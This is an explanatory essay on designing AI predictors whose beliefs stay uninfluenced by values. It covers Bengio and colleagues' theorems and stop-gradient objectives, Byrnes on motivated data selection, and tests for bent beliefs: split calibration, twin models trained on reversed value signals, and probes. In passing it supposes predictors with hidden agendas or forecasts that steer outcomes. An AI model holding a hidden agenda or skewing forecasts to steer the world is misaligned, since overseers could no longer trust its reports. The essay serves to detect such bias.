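If two equally plausible theories put the chance of bridge damage at 5% and 55%, the system averages the two and answers 30%, whereas ordinary training might settle on either one. Shorter theories start with more weight, and each extra bit of length halves it. Bengio and colleagues argue that this disfavours theories with a hidden agenda, since ten extra bits of instructions would reduce a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024. The safeguard is modest, because a large data set can easily outweigh that factor if the longer theory predicts the data better. Bengio and colleagues expect a hidden agenda to make predictions worse, but they call for more research on the threat.

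The training objective uses a fixed data set and never rewards the system for the effects of its answers, but an accurate predictor can still affect the world. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast of its failure is below 50%, and a 90% chance otherwise, because a high forecast makes customers panic. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both prove accurate, so accuracy alone is no reason to prefer one. The 2025 proposal is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and to have a second copy of the system check whether publishing that answer could do harm.

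Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn the proposal into formal requirements. The data must distinguish "someone wrote that the bridge is sound" from "the bridge is sound", and training must treat the second statement as an unknown that might explain the first. Separate code, with criteria that people can inspect, chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts. One suggested objective also puts a stop-gradient inside the beliefs:

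$$J(Q)=J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}};D)+J_{\text{future}}\big(Q_{\text{future}};\mathrm{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})\big)$$

D is the data set, Q_past contains the beliefs that explain it, and Q_future contains forecasts. Errors in the forecasts can't change the explanations, so training can't adjust the interpretation of a photographed crack to make a forecast fit better. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet analysed whether this construction meets their formal requirement.

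Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor to

$$C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

where R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most 0.1%. These numbers are only illustrative. The paper argues that both quantities should be small but doesn't measure either. The theorem also covers only harms that require large or coordinated errors, and it excludes honest mistakes caused by poor data. The paper specifies what the data processing must achieve, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it.

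### Influence without a gradient

Even a perfect stop-gradient leaves indirect routes from values to beliefs. Kunda (1990) explored the possibility that people's motives affect their reasoning through biased strategies for finding, building and judging beliefs. Byrnes describes a similar route in *Valence & Beliefs*. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can't just decide to believe it, but they can search for news stories about violent socialists and read the first 50, and their world model will learn from those stories. An automated inspector that chooses which bridges to photograph could bias its beliefs in the same way by visiting mostly new ones.

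Attention can have this effect without any new data. Byrnes points out that a designer looking for flaws in a new product has to keep thinking about failure, which is unpleasant, and will be tempted to stop early. Developers might build an artificial system that replays rewarded episodes more often or learns from them at a higher rate. Counting each success twice has the same effect on forecasts as leaving out half the failures. It doubles the predicted odds of success, so a true chance of 20% becomes a forecast of 33%, even though the system is trained only to reduce prediction error.

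Byrnes doubts that any practical design can close this route completely. If an AI can direct its own thinking, its desires will affect what it considers and learns. He finds it hard to believe that an AI without this freedom could do innovative science at a human level, though this is a judgement rather than an experimental result. He also expects a sufficiently capable AI to learn habits that correct for the bias, because accurate beliefs are useful.

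Developers can introduce a bias by keeping the versions whose answers they like. Suppose ten versions of a forecaster are right on average, but their estimates of the share of bridges that are sound vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The most optimistic of the ten will overestimate the share by about 4.6 points on average. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 requirements therefore forbid developers from selecting versions based on the consequences of using them. They allow later training runs to include what happened after an earlier version's release, though these data can be incomplete. If a city inspects only the bridges that a forecaster flags, the next data set will contain no record of the damage the forecaster missed.

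### Tests for bent beliefs

Because of these routes, developers need to test the beliefs themselves as well as check the path of the gradient. One test compares calibration for welcome and unwelcome outcomes. In a constructed example, a forecaster answers 400 questions where "yes" is welcome, such as "Will this bridge pass its load test?", and 400 where "yes" is unwelcome, such as "Will this bridge need emergency repairs?" It gives "yes" a probability of 30% on every question.

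| Questions | Forecasts | Average forecast of "yes" | "Yes" outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" is welcome | 400 | 30% | 88 (22%) |
| "Yes" is unwelcome | 400 | 30% | 152 (38%) |
| All questions | 800 | 30% | 240 (30%) |

An ordinary calibration test would find no error, because 30% of all the events happened. The two groups need separate scores:

$$\text{lean}=(\bar q_W-f_W)-(\bar q_U-f_U)$$

Here q̄ is the average forecast, f is how often the answer was "yes", and W and U stand for the welcome and unwelcome questions. The lean is 0.08 − (−0.08), or 16 percentage points, which is about five standard errors. In the exponential form, this corresponds to a kU of roughly 0.4. A forecaster that overestimated the chance of "yes" by 8 points on every question would have a lean of zero.

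Smaller biases take more data to detect. If the forecaster were off by two points in each direction, it would take about 1,050 questions per group for the bias to reach two standard errors. Someone also has to record the outcomes of a random sample of bridges, not just the ones the forecaster flagged. The cause can't be inferred from the bias alone, since a forecaster with too little data on wear and tear could also expect too many passes and too few repairs.

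Twin models can help to identify the cause. Developers train two copies from the same starting weights, but reverse the value signal for one of them, much as Howe and Carroll rewarded models in opposite directions. If the bias follows the exponential form, the twins' forecasts q₊ and q₋ satisfy

$$\ln\frac{q_+}{1-q_+}-\ln\frac{q_-}{1-q_-}=2kU$$

If the true chance is 20% and kU = 1, one twin forecasts 40.5% and the other 8.4%. Averaging their log odds recovers the 20%, and developers can do this without knowing k or U. They would also need pairs trained on the same signal from different random starts, to see how much forecasts vary by chance.

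Comparing the twins can also show which route the influence took. If both learn from the same fixed data in the same order, and no value gradient reaches the beliefs, the belief weights should be identical apart from rounding errors. Any larger difference means the separation has failed. If the twins then collect their own data and their beliefs diverge, the cause is the choice of data.

Reversing the values can't expose every bias. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper defines a related symmetry, under which swapping futures that were equally likely beforehand shouldn't change the predictor's behaviour. In their example, a number moves up or down at random, and each forecast influences which way it moves. The symmetry rules out a predictor that steers the number towards 7 from both sides, but allows one that steers it towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. Twins would likewise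 miss any distortion that both value signals produce, such as general overconfidence. The paper presents its symmetry as a specification, not as a practical test of a finished system.

Comparing new probes with old ones can show whether a model's activations still contain a fact after value training. Developers train one probe before the value training and another afterwards, using bridges that engineers have checked, then test both on different bridges. If only the old probe fails, the information has probably moved to a different direction in the activations. If the new one fails too, the information may be gone, although a more powerful method, such as the new decoders Cloud and colleagues trained, might still find it.

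But a new probe is a poor test for tilt. If the inspector represents a 30% chance of damage as 5%, a probe trained on the engineers' labels can learn to translate that representation back into 30%. The probe will look accurate while the inspector's own decisions still rely on 5%. Developers also need to check those decisions, for example by finding the repair cost at which the inspector stops recommending repairs. If damage costs 100 and a repair would prevent it, an inspector that uses the true probability should stop recommending repairs at a cost of 30, while the tilted one will stop at 5.
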